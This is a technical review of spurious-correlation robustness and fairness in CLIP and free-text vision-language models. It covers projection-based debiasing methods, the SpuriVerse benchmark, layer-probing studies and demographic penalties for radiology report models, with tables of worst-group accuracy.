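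Naming the background in each class description has worked better on weaker models. It raised the ResNet-50's WGA on Waterbirds by 19 points in Zhang and Ré's experiment. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, found a similar rise for a CLIP ViT-B/32, from 27.9% to 43.5%. Both models started far below the 59.4% baseline of Setlur and colleagues, so the claim that such prompts don't help is too general.

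The bottom row of the table shows that CLIP identifies the background correctly in at least 90.6% of the images in every group, although it often gets the bird wrong. Setlur and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of contrastive pre-training in which the class and the spurious attribute usually occur together. Captions that mention either one then accompany nearly the same images, so the text encoder learns almost the same embedding for both. If the core feature is noisy, the image encoder gives more weight to the spurious one. The text "waterbird" then works largely as a detector of water, and more training data of the same kind doesn't correct this.

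Setlur and colleagues' method, Prompting for Robustness, uses CLIP to label the spurious attribute in each training image and then trains a linear classifier with group DRO. It is essentially debiased prompt tuning with a different classifier. On Waterbirds it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training and 93.2% with true group labels. Setlur and colleagues prove that its worst-group error exceeds the bound for group DRO by at most a term proportional to CLIP's error in labelling the attribute. Describing the spurious feature helps far more when the description is used to label images than when it is added to the class prompt.

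They also applied the method to 2,400 chest X-rays, where a drain in the chest is a spurious sign of a collapsed lung. GPT-4V, a model that answers questions about images, labelled the drains. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.8% to 68.6%, but the drains had no human labels, so the test groups also depend on GPT-4V's labels.

### Deleting a described direction

Projection methods change the embeddings without training the encoders. RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, asks a language model for spurious differences between the classes. For Waterbirds, the answer might be "water background" and "land background". The difference between the embeddings of these two texts gives a direction $v$, and RoboShot removes the part of each image embedding $x$ that lies along it:

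$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

Adila and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions. The first coordinate measures water, with negative values for land, and the second measures resemblance to a landbird, with negative values for waterbirds. A landbird over water has the embedding (0.7, 0.3). The class embeddings also contain some background, so "landbird" is (−0.4, 0.6) and "waterbird" is (0.4, −0.6).

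The inner product of the image with "landbird" is −0.28 + 0.18 = −0.10, and with "waterbird" it is 0.10, so the model gives the wrong answer. Now suppose the described direction is (0.9, 0.1), mostly water with a little landbird mixed in. Its inner product with the image is 0.66 and with itself 0.82, so the correction subtracts 0.805 times the direction:

$$(0.7,\;0.3)-0.805\,(0.9,\;0.1)=(-0.024,\;0.220)$$

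The inner product with "landbird" is now 0.14 and the answer is right, even though the description was slightly inaccurate. RoboShot then prompts for helpful features, such as beak shape, and adds the image's component along each of their directions instead of subtracting it. With a helpful direction of (0.1, 0.9), the embedding becomes (−0.001, 0.434), which increases the margin for "landbird".

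The same example shows how accurate the description has to be. If the direction is (1, t), the landbird over water is classified correctly only when t is below 3/7, meaning that the direction contains less than 43% as much landbird as water. A negative t means that some waterbird is mixed in, which seems likelier because texts about water resemble texts about waterbirds. The landbird over water is then still classified correctly, but a landbird on land, at (−0.7, 0.3), is misclassified once t falls below −3/7. A poor description can therefore make the model misclassify images that it used to classify correctly.

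Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, propose two further versions. PRISM-mini takes the text embeddings of all the spurious attributes that a language model suggests, makes them the columns of a matrix $A$ and removes everything they span:

$$P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

Project-Probe-Aggregate applies the same kind of projection to the class names, with the opposite aim of making its first model more biased.

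The full PRISM learns its projection. A language model writes a scene description for every combination of class and attribute, such as a waterbird in a forest. Let $t_{a,y}$ be the projected embedding of the description with attribute $a$ and class $y$. Up to constant factors, training minimises

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{a\neq a'}\big(1-t_{a,y}\cdot t_{a',y}\big)+\sum_{a}\sum_{y\neq y'}\max\big(0,\;t_{a,y}\cdot t_{a,y'}-m\big)$$

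The left-hand sum pulls together descriptions of the same class in different surroundings. The right-hand sum pushes apart descriptions of different classes in the same surroundings until their similarity is below the margin $m$. Training uses no images. The method then applies the learned projection to both images and class names, assuming that a spurious correlation looks the same in both.

### When the description also contains the class

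Adila and colleagues report that RoboShot raised WGA by an average of 15.98 points over zero-shot baselines on nine image and text datasets. Mertia and colleagues reran these methods on CLIP ViT-L/14 and got much more uneven results. The table gives WGA on three datasets with one spurious feature each. The results in its lower half come from a linear classifier fitted to the corrected embeddings of the training images.

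| Method | Waterbirds | BFFHQ, 0.5% exceptions | BAR, 1% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, uncorrected | 39.6% | 37.6% | 74.7% |
| Zero-shot with RoboShot | 41.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Zero-shot with PRISM-mini | 53.4% | 39.2% | 74.7% |
| Zero-shot with PRISM | 67.9% | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Linear probe, uncorrected | 73.7% | 78.0% | 70.4% |
| Linear probe with RoboShot | 63.6% | 56.0% | 54.9% |
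| Linear probe with PRISM-mini | 70.6% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| Linear probe with PRISM | 64.8% | 83.2% | 81.7% |

PRISM clearly improves zero-shot classification on Waterbirds and BFFHQ. The BFFHQ result is the best argument for using words, because the training set has hardly any exceptions, but PRISM doesn't need them, and its zero-shot WGA is higher than that of both linear probes. But on Waterbirds, an uncorrected probe does better than any of the projections. Anyone who already has class labels should therefore compare a projection with a probe as well as with the zero-shot model.

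RoboShot's collapse on BFFHQ and BAR suggests that it deleted information about the classes. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen in projections like PRISM-mini's. Suppose the embedding of "a photo of a male doctor" is $c+a$ and that of "a photo of a female doctor" is $c-a$, where $c$ represents the doctor and $a$ represents sex. The two embeddings span both $c$ and $a$, so projecting out both embeddings removes $c$ as well as $a$. Projecting out only their difference, $2a$, leaves $c$ intact.

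PRISM-mini usually embeds attributes without class names, which should reduce the problem, and RoboShot already uses differences between embeddings. But a difference such as "water background" minus "land background" still contains some information about the class if the text encoder has learned nearly the same embedding for "water" and "waterbird", as Setlur and colleagues argue.

Lian and colleagues also avoid deleting the whole direction. They split an embedding into a part along the unwanted directions and a part at right angles to them, and shrink the unwanted part. This limits how far the embedding can move, and they prove a bound on the resulting change in similarity between an image and a text. Their tests measure social bias, so they don't show whether the gentler correction would also raise WGA on Waterbirds.

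### Two spurious features at once

Correcting for one spurious feature can increase the harm from another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues named this the whac-a-mole effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) and built UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious features, to expose it.

The odds calculation used earlier for birds shows one way this can happen. Suppose a car's appearance alone gives 90% accuracy, and the background and the object each favour the usual class by 19 to 1. If only the object is misleading, the background cancels it out and accuracy is 90%. If both are misleading, accuracy is 15%. Removing the background from the model's evidence raises accuracy from 15% to 55% where both are misleading, but lowers it from 90% to 55% where only the object is. The model relies on the object as much as before, but the background no longer offsets it. A model may also learn to rely more on the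 remaining feature, which makes the effect worse.

Mertia and colleagues also tested word-based corrections on UrbanCars. In the "true features" rows, they replaced the language model's guesses with descriptions of the actual backgrounds and objects. WGA again covers only the groups where both features are misleading.

| Correction | WGA, zero-shot rule | WGA, linear probe | Overall accuracy, linear probe |
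|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 38.71% | 81.18% |
| RoboShot | 0.00% | 8.06% | 72.40% |
| PRISM | 1.61% | 3.23% | 61.49% |
| PRISM, true features | 30.65% | 17.74% | 67.94% |
| PRISM-mini | 6.45% | 11.29% | 73.79% |
| PRISM-mini, true features | 9.68% | 20.97% | 76.61% |

The WGA figures are all multiples of 1/62. The uncorrected probe therefore classified 24 images in its worst group correctly, compared with 2 after PRISM's correction and 11 when PRISM was given the true features. Even with so few images, the drop from 24 to 2 is far too large to be due to chance.

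Bad guesses explain part of the failure, since PRISM and PRISM-mini did better under both rules when given the true features. Mertia and colleagues note that a language model can guess that pickups often appear in the countryside, but is unlikely to guess an object that the dataset's makers pasted in. Even with better descriptions, though, both methods still did worse than the uncorrected probe.

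Their proposed reason is that the two spurious features overlap. They measured a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the text directions for the background and the object. Deleting one direction leaves $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}$, or 81%, of the length of the other, and the classifier can shift to relying on what remains.

This explains why correcting a single feature isn't enough, but not why the correction fails when the developer names both. The projection in PRISM-mini removes everything its attribute directions span, even when they overlap, yet it reached only 20.97% with the true features. Mertia and colleagues offer another explanation that seems more likely, which is that removing several described directions also removes information about the class. Overall accuracy fell with every correction, as it would if the classifier had become worse at recognising the cars.

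The ambiguous class names probably made this worse, because a text direction for an urban background is likely to contain part of "urban car". Seven of the eight example sentences that Mertia and colleagues published for the true-features test identify the vehicle only as an "urban car" or "country car". Repeating the test with sentences that name body types, as the prompts of Sarridis and colleagues do, would show how much of the failure comes from projection and how much from ambiguous words.

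The experiment also doesn't rule out using words for several features. FairerCLIP adjusts both image and text embeddings to make them statistically independent of an attribute that the user names. It reached a WGA of 58.06% under the zero-shot rule, well above the uncorrected probe, but only 8.06% when followed by a linear classifier. The comparison does not include the approach that worked best with words on Waterbirds, in which CLIP labels the named attributes and training then balances the groups.

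### A correction without words

Mertia and colleagues' own method uses only class labels and the similarity between images. It relies on their finding that the most similar UrbanCars images from different classes nearly always share a background or an object. The method collects a set $\mathcal P$ of training pairs from different classes with a similarity above one threshold, and a set $\mathcal Q$ of training pairs from the same class with a similarity below another.

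It then learns a square matrix $W$ that transforms every image embedding. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two images after the transformation and $[z]_+$ means $z$ or zero, whichever is larger, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\big[s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}\big]_+ +\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\big[m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}\big]_+$$

The embeddings of a sedan and a pickup on the same city street, for example, move apart until their similarity falls to $m_{\text{push}}$, after which the pair no longer contributes to the loss. The embeddings of two sedans in different surroundings move closer until their similarity reaches $m_{\text{pull}}$. The matrix has about 590,000 entries and starts as the identity, so training begins from the original embeddings. A linear classifier then learns the task from the transformed embeddings.

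Both parts of the loss are necessary. In single runs on UrbanCars, WGA was 83.87% with both, 48.39% when the loss only pushed pairs apart, and 6.45% when it only pulled them together. Removing the margins from the full loss lowered WGA by 4.84 points, or three images.

The claimed WGA of 81.18% matches the main results, where it is the mean of three runs with a linear classifier. The mean under the zero-shot rule is identical, either by coincidence or by error. In the supplement, a single run gives 83.87% with the linear classifier but only 66.13% under the zero-shot rule. The linear classifier result therefore looks solid, but the zero-shot result is uncertain. Even 66.13% would beat the best competing method, SEM, which reached 61.29% by suppressing parts of the text embeddings that respond to many unrelated prompts.

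The advantage is less impressive on Waterbirds. The word-free method reached a WGA of 80.0% with a linear classifier and 82.0% under the zero-shot rule, compared with 73.7% for the uncorrected probe. Yang and colleagues reached 89.7% by plain contrastive fine-tuning of the same type of encoder, although the two evaluations may differ in other ways. Mertia and colleagues also tuned their method's two thresholds and two margins on a validation set for each dataset. They don't state the tuning criterion, but if it was WGA, the method needs group labels for validation, like most competing methods.

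Because it needs no text, the method also works on encoders trained only on images, though it added little to one of these, DINOv3. An uncorrected linear probe on DINOv3 embeddings already had a WGA of 80.65% on UrbanCars, and the learned matrix raised this to 83.87%, a difference of two images. Replacing CLIP with DINOv3 gained almost as much as correcting CLIP's embeddings, which makes it an alternative for developers who can choose their encoder.

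## Models that answer in free text

Unlike CLIP, vision-language models such as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL generate answers as free text. Many of them use a CLIP-style image encoder, so they can inherit its reliance on backgrounds. Their language models have also learned from text which answers are likely, and this adds a source of error that CLIP doesn't have.

### From image to sentence

These models have three parts. A vision encoder $E$ turns the image into a set of vectors, a projector $\psi$ maps those vectors into the space of the language model's word embeddings, and the language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, write the probability of a response $r$ to an image $x$ as

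$$p(r\mid x,u)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p\big(r_t\mid \psi(E(x)),\,u,\,r_{<t}\big)$$

where $u$ is the instruction and $r_{<t}$ are the tokens already written.

Instruction tuning fine-tunes the model on images paired with instructions and written answers, minimising the negative log probability of the answers. It is the counterpart of ordinary classifier training. Developers often freeze the encoder and train only the projector and low-rank updates to the language model.

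Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers instead. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) had a model write eight answers to each question and made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Three quarters of the maximum reward was for a correct final answer, and the rest was for following a set format.

Neither objective measures how the model reached its answer. If nearly every ostrich in the training data has two legs, a model that always answers "two" gets a low loss and a high reward.

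### Groups without a fixed list of classes

For a yes/no question, the answer can take the place of the class. Suppose the question is whether an image contains a cup, and cups often appear on dining tables. Images then fall into four groups, depending on whether a cup is present and whether a table is present. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides images this way. A model that relies on the table will miss a cup on a lawn and report a cup on an empty table. Researchers call the second error, reporting an absent object, a hallucination.

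A longer text, such as a radiology report, is rarely just right or wrong. Bhosale and colleagues therefore group the images by an attribute of the patient and compare mean scores. If $M_a$ is the mean score for group $a$, the gap is

$$\Delta M=\max_a M_a-\min_a M_a$$

Groups like these don't account for class, which can hide a failure. On Waterbirds, the pre-trained CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classifies 84.8% of test images with land backgrounds and 82.5% of those with water backgrounds, a gap of 2.3 points, but only 34.0% of waterbirds on land. The background averages hide this failure because most images on either background show landbirds, which the model usually classifies correctly.

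### Misleading context and expected answers

A free-text model can give a wrong answer because of a misleading detail elsewhere in the picture. For example, it may describe the weather as rainy because a person is holding an umbrella, although the sun is shining. It can also give the answer that its language model makes most likely, whatever the relevant part of the picture shows. Zhou and colleagues studied this with VLMBias, a dataset that pairs normal images with edited ones, such as an ostrich with a third leg.

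Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of 197 normal images but on only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 images it got right, it gave the same answer for the edited version. Rewording the question as a command to count the legs made little difference.

Editing the picture helps separate the two causes. If removing the umbrella corrects the answer, the umbrella probably caused the error. If changing the detail in question leaves the answer the same, expectation is the likelier cause, unless the encoder did not capture the change.

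Answering from expectation still relies on a spurious feature as defined earlier, here the animal's species. The model has to recognise an ostrich before it can answer "two legs" this way, and species predicts the number of legs very well in training. But the correct answer for a three-legged ostrich is three, and it would still be three if another three-legged animal replaced the ostrich.

### How SpuriVerse found 124 patterns

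Nobody can label every correlation in the training data of a large free-text model, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. The team then asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from spurious correlations, and it picked out 1,717. Two annotators from the team accepted 194 of them.

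For each of the 194 patterns, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without, and the team edited them where necessary. An image generator then produced ten images from each description. The benchmark includes the 124 patterns where the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max.

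This is close to a replacement test, but ten images is a small sample. If a feature had no effect and a model answered half of the images in each set correctly on average, the difference in accuracy would still reach 30 points about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would reach it about 35% of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, most of the patterns are probably real, but some may have passed by chance.

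The benchmark also uses "spurious" loosely. One category covers visual resemblance, such as mistaking a mannequin for a real person. A mannequin's human shape is part of what makes it a mannequin, so no edit could remove the shape while leaving the correct answer unchanged.

### How the models scored

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original photographs, on the generated images with the misleading feature, and on 1,240 randomly drawn questions from the same source benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

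| Model | Original photographs | Generated images | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original photographs, partly because those questions were selected from ones GPT-4o got wrong, and models tend to share errors. The random questions include the many easy ones that GPT-4o got right, so the gap between the columns overstates the harm from misleading features. A fairer comparison would use other questions that GPT-4o got wrong for reasons unrelated to spurious features.

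Unlike CLIP's text encoder, these models can follow an instruction to ignore something. Warning GPT-4o of spurious features and asking it to describe them before answering raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on random questions fell by only 2 points. With the same prompt, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained about 14 points each, with almost no loss elsewhere. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning helped only GPT-4o, by 9 points.

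### What the transfer to new patterns establishes

Yang, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, using 80% of the patterns for training and validation and the remaining 20% for testing. They repeated this with five different splits. In the table, "Misleading" refers to the original photographs of the held-out patterns.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading | Llama-3.2-11B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random |
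|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Random questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and random questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The gains on new patterns are far too large to be noise. They also carry over from generated images to real photographs, so the models didn't just learn the style of the image generator. The team concludes that models can learn a general ability to avoid shortcuts and attend to the whole scene.

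The drop on random questions suggests another possibility, that the model learned to avoid the most tempting option. Every picture in the generated training set contains a feature that points to a wrong answer, so a model can lower its loss this way. The habit would also help on new misleading pictures but hurt where the tempting option is correct.

Qwen's answers changed selectively rather than at random. If every question had two options, Qwen would have to reverse 22% of its answers at random to fall from 81.2% to 67.2% on random questions. The same rate of reversal would raise its accuracy on the misleading photographs only to about 42%, not 78.4%. But a simple bias could also produce selective changes. For instance, if "no" is usually correct on the misleading photographs, as with a person who carries ski poles but isn't skiing, learning to answer "no" more often would raise accuracy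 on those photographs and lower it on random questions.

The team had already generated the images needed to check this, showing the same scenes without the misleading feature. A model that had learned to ignore the feature would also do well on these images, while one that had learned to distrust the obvious answer would do worse. The published fine-tuning results don't include them. The experiment shows that something useful transfers between patterns, but not that the model has learned to use the image better.

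### Where the expected answer takes over

A model may report two legs for an ostrich edited to have three because its image encoder didn't capture the third leg or because the language model overrode that information. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, at each layer of the language model to predict the count from the internal state at the last position of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. When the model gave the expected count instead of the true one, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B model. The encoder had therefore captured the edit in many of these failures.

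They also fine-tuned the 3B model on VLMBias pairs by reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. The training and test images come from the same dataset, so familiarity may account for part of the rise. They then replaced layers of the original model with fine-tuned ones, starting from the output end. Replacing more layers recovered more of the gain, and the largest increase came when the replacement covered the last 14 to 20 of the 36 layers. Replacing only the middle layers gave an accuracy of 24.3%.

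Zhou and colleagues call this a coarse test because layers from two versions of a model may not fit together, so they rely more on swapping internal states. They ran the model on the normal image, replaced the state at the last prompt position in one layer with the state from the edited image, and measured how far the score of the true count rose relative to that of the expected count. The average rise was 0.067 at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the end. Nearly all the jump at layer 27 came from its attention step, in which the last position gathers information from the others.

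A swap at the end reproduces the model's response to the edited image, so 0.301 is the full average effect of the edit. This effect multiplies the odds of the true count against the expected one by only $e^{0.301}$, or 1.35. Swaps in earlier layers are weaker evidence, because the remaining layers still use information from the unedited image and can overwrite the new state. The experiment shows roughly where the edit begins to affect the answer, but not that the middle layers are irrelevant.

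The same study blurred the images in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even outlines were unrecognisable. The 3B model kept its original answer at every step on 32.2% of questions, the 7B model on 28.7% and a LLaVA model on 48.1%. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct.

The 93.3% is close to what we should expect, because the unchanged answers are the ones the model gave for the sharp images, when it was right 92.7% of the time. A model that uses the details of sharp images but says "no" whenever it can't see would get a similar result. If half the correct answers are "no", about half of its answers will stay the same, and about 93% of those will be correct. The blur test therefore shows that models keep answering when they should say that they can't see, but it doesn't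 show that they ignored the details of the sharp image.

### Removing dominant text directions

In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) attribute some of these errors to the projector. They argue that it moves image vectors too close to those of ordinary text, so common language patterns obscure visual detail. To find those patterns, they computed the directions along which the token embeddings of many captions vary most. The few directions with the most variation were nearly the same for every caption dataset they tried.

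Their correction removes the variation along the top $k$ directions $k_i$ from each image vector $v$:

$$v\leftarrow v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)k_i$$

Here $m$ is the average text vector. After the correction, every image vector has the same coordinate as $m$ along each removed direction. RoboShot and PRISM-mini remove directions in much the same way, but they get them from descriptions of a particular spurious feature. The directions here come from text in general, so nobody has to name the feature.

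Saini and colleagues applied this with $k=2$, training only the projector and keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. The table gives CLAIR scores, which are a language model's ratings of how well a caption matches a reference. VRSBench consists of aerial and satellite images, and TextCaps consists of photographs that contain writing.

| Model and dataset | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With directions removed |
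|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VRSBench | 63.9 | 72.3 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VRSBench | 54.1 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TextCaps | 70.0 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextCaps | 56.6 | 60.3 | 63.8 |

Removing the directions raises average scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is consistent, but a higher average doesn't show that a model relies less on spurious features.

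The version without training provides more relevant evidence. It was tested on images that contain a dining table but lack the objects that usually appear with one, such as cups and bottles, so these images are effectively a minority group. The correction cut the rate at which the model invented those objects by more than half on average. In a general test of captions, the share with at least one invented object fell from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen and from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA. LLaVA also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present (75.1%, down from 77.9%), so part of its improvement may come from naming fewer objects overall.

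The ablations vary the number of directions and the layer where the correction acts, but they don't compare the text directions with other high-variance directions, so the benefit may not depend on language. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that a few directions may not capture the bias when images are very unlike the training data.

### A penalty on demographic information

*FairLLaVA* (March 2026) addresses models that write medical reports. These models may describe X-rays less accurately for one group of patients than for another, and may have learned to link findings with cues to age, sex or race, much as PubMedCLIP's diagnoses varied with clothing clips. The method penalises mutual information between the patient's demographic attribute and the language model's hidden state, that is, how much one reveals about the other.

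A small classifier $\phi$ learns to predict the attribute $a_i$ from the hidden state $h_i$, taken from a middle layer. For a batch of $B$ images, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\log\phi(a_i\mid h_i)-\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\log\phi(a_i\mid h_j)$$

The penalty compares how well a patient's own hidden state predicts the attribute with how well other patients' states do. Suppose half the patients are women and $\phi$ always gives the correct sex a probability of 0.9. The left-hand term is then −0.11, the average in the right-hand term is −1.20, and the penalty is 1.10. If $\phi$ does no better than chance and gives each sex a probability of 0.5, both terms are −0.69 and the penalty is zero.

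At each step, training improves $\phi$, freezes it, and then adjusts the projector and the low-rank updates to reduce both the penalty and the ordinary language loss. The method needs demographic labels during training but not afterwards. A penalty near zero shows only that this classifier can't detect the attribute, since a stronger one still might.

Bhosale and colleagues compared FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model trained without the penalty, on the chest X-ray collections MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. RadGraph-F1 measures how closely the findings in a generated report match those in the reference report, and GREEN uses a language model to judge clinically significant errors. Each cell gives LLaVA-Rad's score followed by FairLLaVA's.

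| Dataset and score | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph-F1 | 6.2 → 3.5 | 20.0 → 5.6 | 2.2 → 0.5 | 29.8 → 28.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR, GREEN | 8.0 → 10.0 | 16.9 → 12.3 | 2.3 → 1.8 | 35.8 → 34.3 |
| PadChest, RadGraph-F1 | – | 3.9 → 3.5 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 15.7 |
| PadChest, GREEN | – | 31.5 → 30.5 | 4.8 → 4.6 | 39.8 → 40.0 |

The large reduction in the age gap on MIMIC-CXR is the best result. The penalty had little effect on PadChest, where an age gap of 30.5 points remains and the overall score is only 40.0. The race gap on MIMIC-CXR widened, as measured by the GREEN score, but it narrowed from 6.3 to 4.8 in comparisons between patients of the same sex and age group. Some groups are also very small, with 51 Hispanic and 77 Asian patients in one breakdown of the test set.

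Unlike the failures on Waterbirds, these gaps don't always hurt the rarest groups most. White patients are the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR but never had the best scores, while Black patients almost always did. That may be why balancing the data didn't reliably narrow the gaps. Resampling nearly doubled the race gap in GREEN, to 15.3 points.

A gap between age groups may arise because older patients' X-rays are harder to describe, rather than because of a spurious feature. Bhosale and colleagues tested this by matching similar X-rays with the same findings from patients in different groups. The RadGraph-F1 gap between matched patients fell from 13.7 to 6.7 points for race and from 27.4 to 20.3 for age, but only from 17.9 to 16.9 for sex.

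Removing demographic information can also remove real medical differences. If a disease is more common in men, a hidden state that encodes the disease also contains some information about sex. In one set of reference reports, fluid around the lungs was 7.8 percentage points more common in women than in men, while in FairLLaVA's reports for the same patients, the difference was 3.5 points. The comparison doesn't include LLaVA-Rad, so the penalty may not be the cause of the smaller difference.

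For HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs, the FairLLaVA team reports equity-scaled scores, which divide the overall score by $1+\Delta M$, where $\Delta M$ is the gap between groups. Compared with an ordinary LLaVA, FairLLaVA raised equity-scaled diagnostic accuracy from 14.1 to 19.6 for sex and from 2.0 to 2.6 for age. These scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the units. A one-point gap halves the score when accuracy is written as a percentage but barely changes it when accuracy is written as a fraction. The age score of 2.6 also implies that a large gap remains, at least 18 points between age groups if overall accuracy was at least 50%.

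### Evidence on newer models

Newer versions have replaced all 15 models tested on SpuriVerse, so the benchmark's scores apply to systems from early 2025. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published worst-group accuracies for the leading closed models, such as the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus families or their successors.

The available group results cover open models. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested versions of LLaVA 1.6, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama on seven datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. These models had higher average accuracy than vision models trained for each task, but similar differences between groups, and larger models were not reliably fairer. The paper defines groups by attribute alone, not by attribute and class together, which could hide failures like the one on waterbirds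 over land, although it also lists a measure that compares error rates within each class. Its CelebA task is classifying wavy hair, so the results aren't comparable with those for blond hair. In its tests of the vision models, most specialised methods did not clearly beat well-tuned ordinary training, but data augmentation often did.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) tests a method called PURGE on two newer open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. PURGE trains a model to stop giving certain answers. The paper reports fewer hallucinations, with overall performance maintained or improved in most settings. One version of PURGE reinforces correct answers on images that show an object without its spurious cue, and makes "yes" less likely on images that show the cue without the object.

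Training on these images could teach the opposite correlation. If the training set includes only cups without tables and tables without cups, a table perfectly predicts the answer "no". A model could then stop reporting cups on empty tables but start missing cups that really are on tables. For evaluation, the method holds out images that show both the object and the cue, and accuracy on those images would show whether this has happened.
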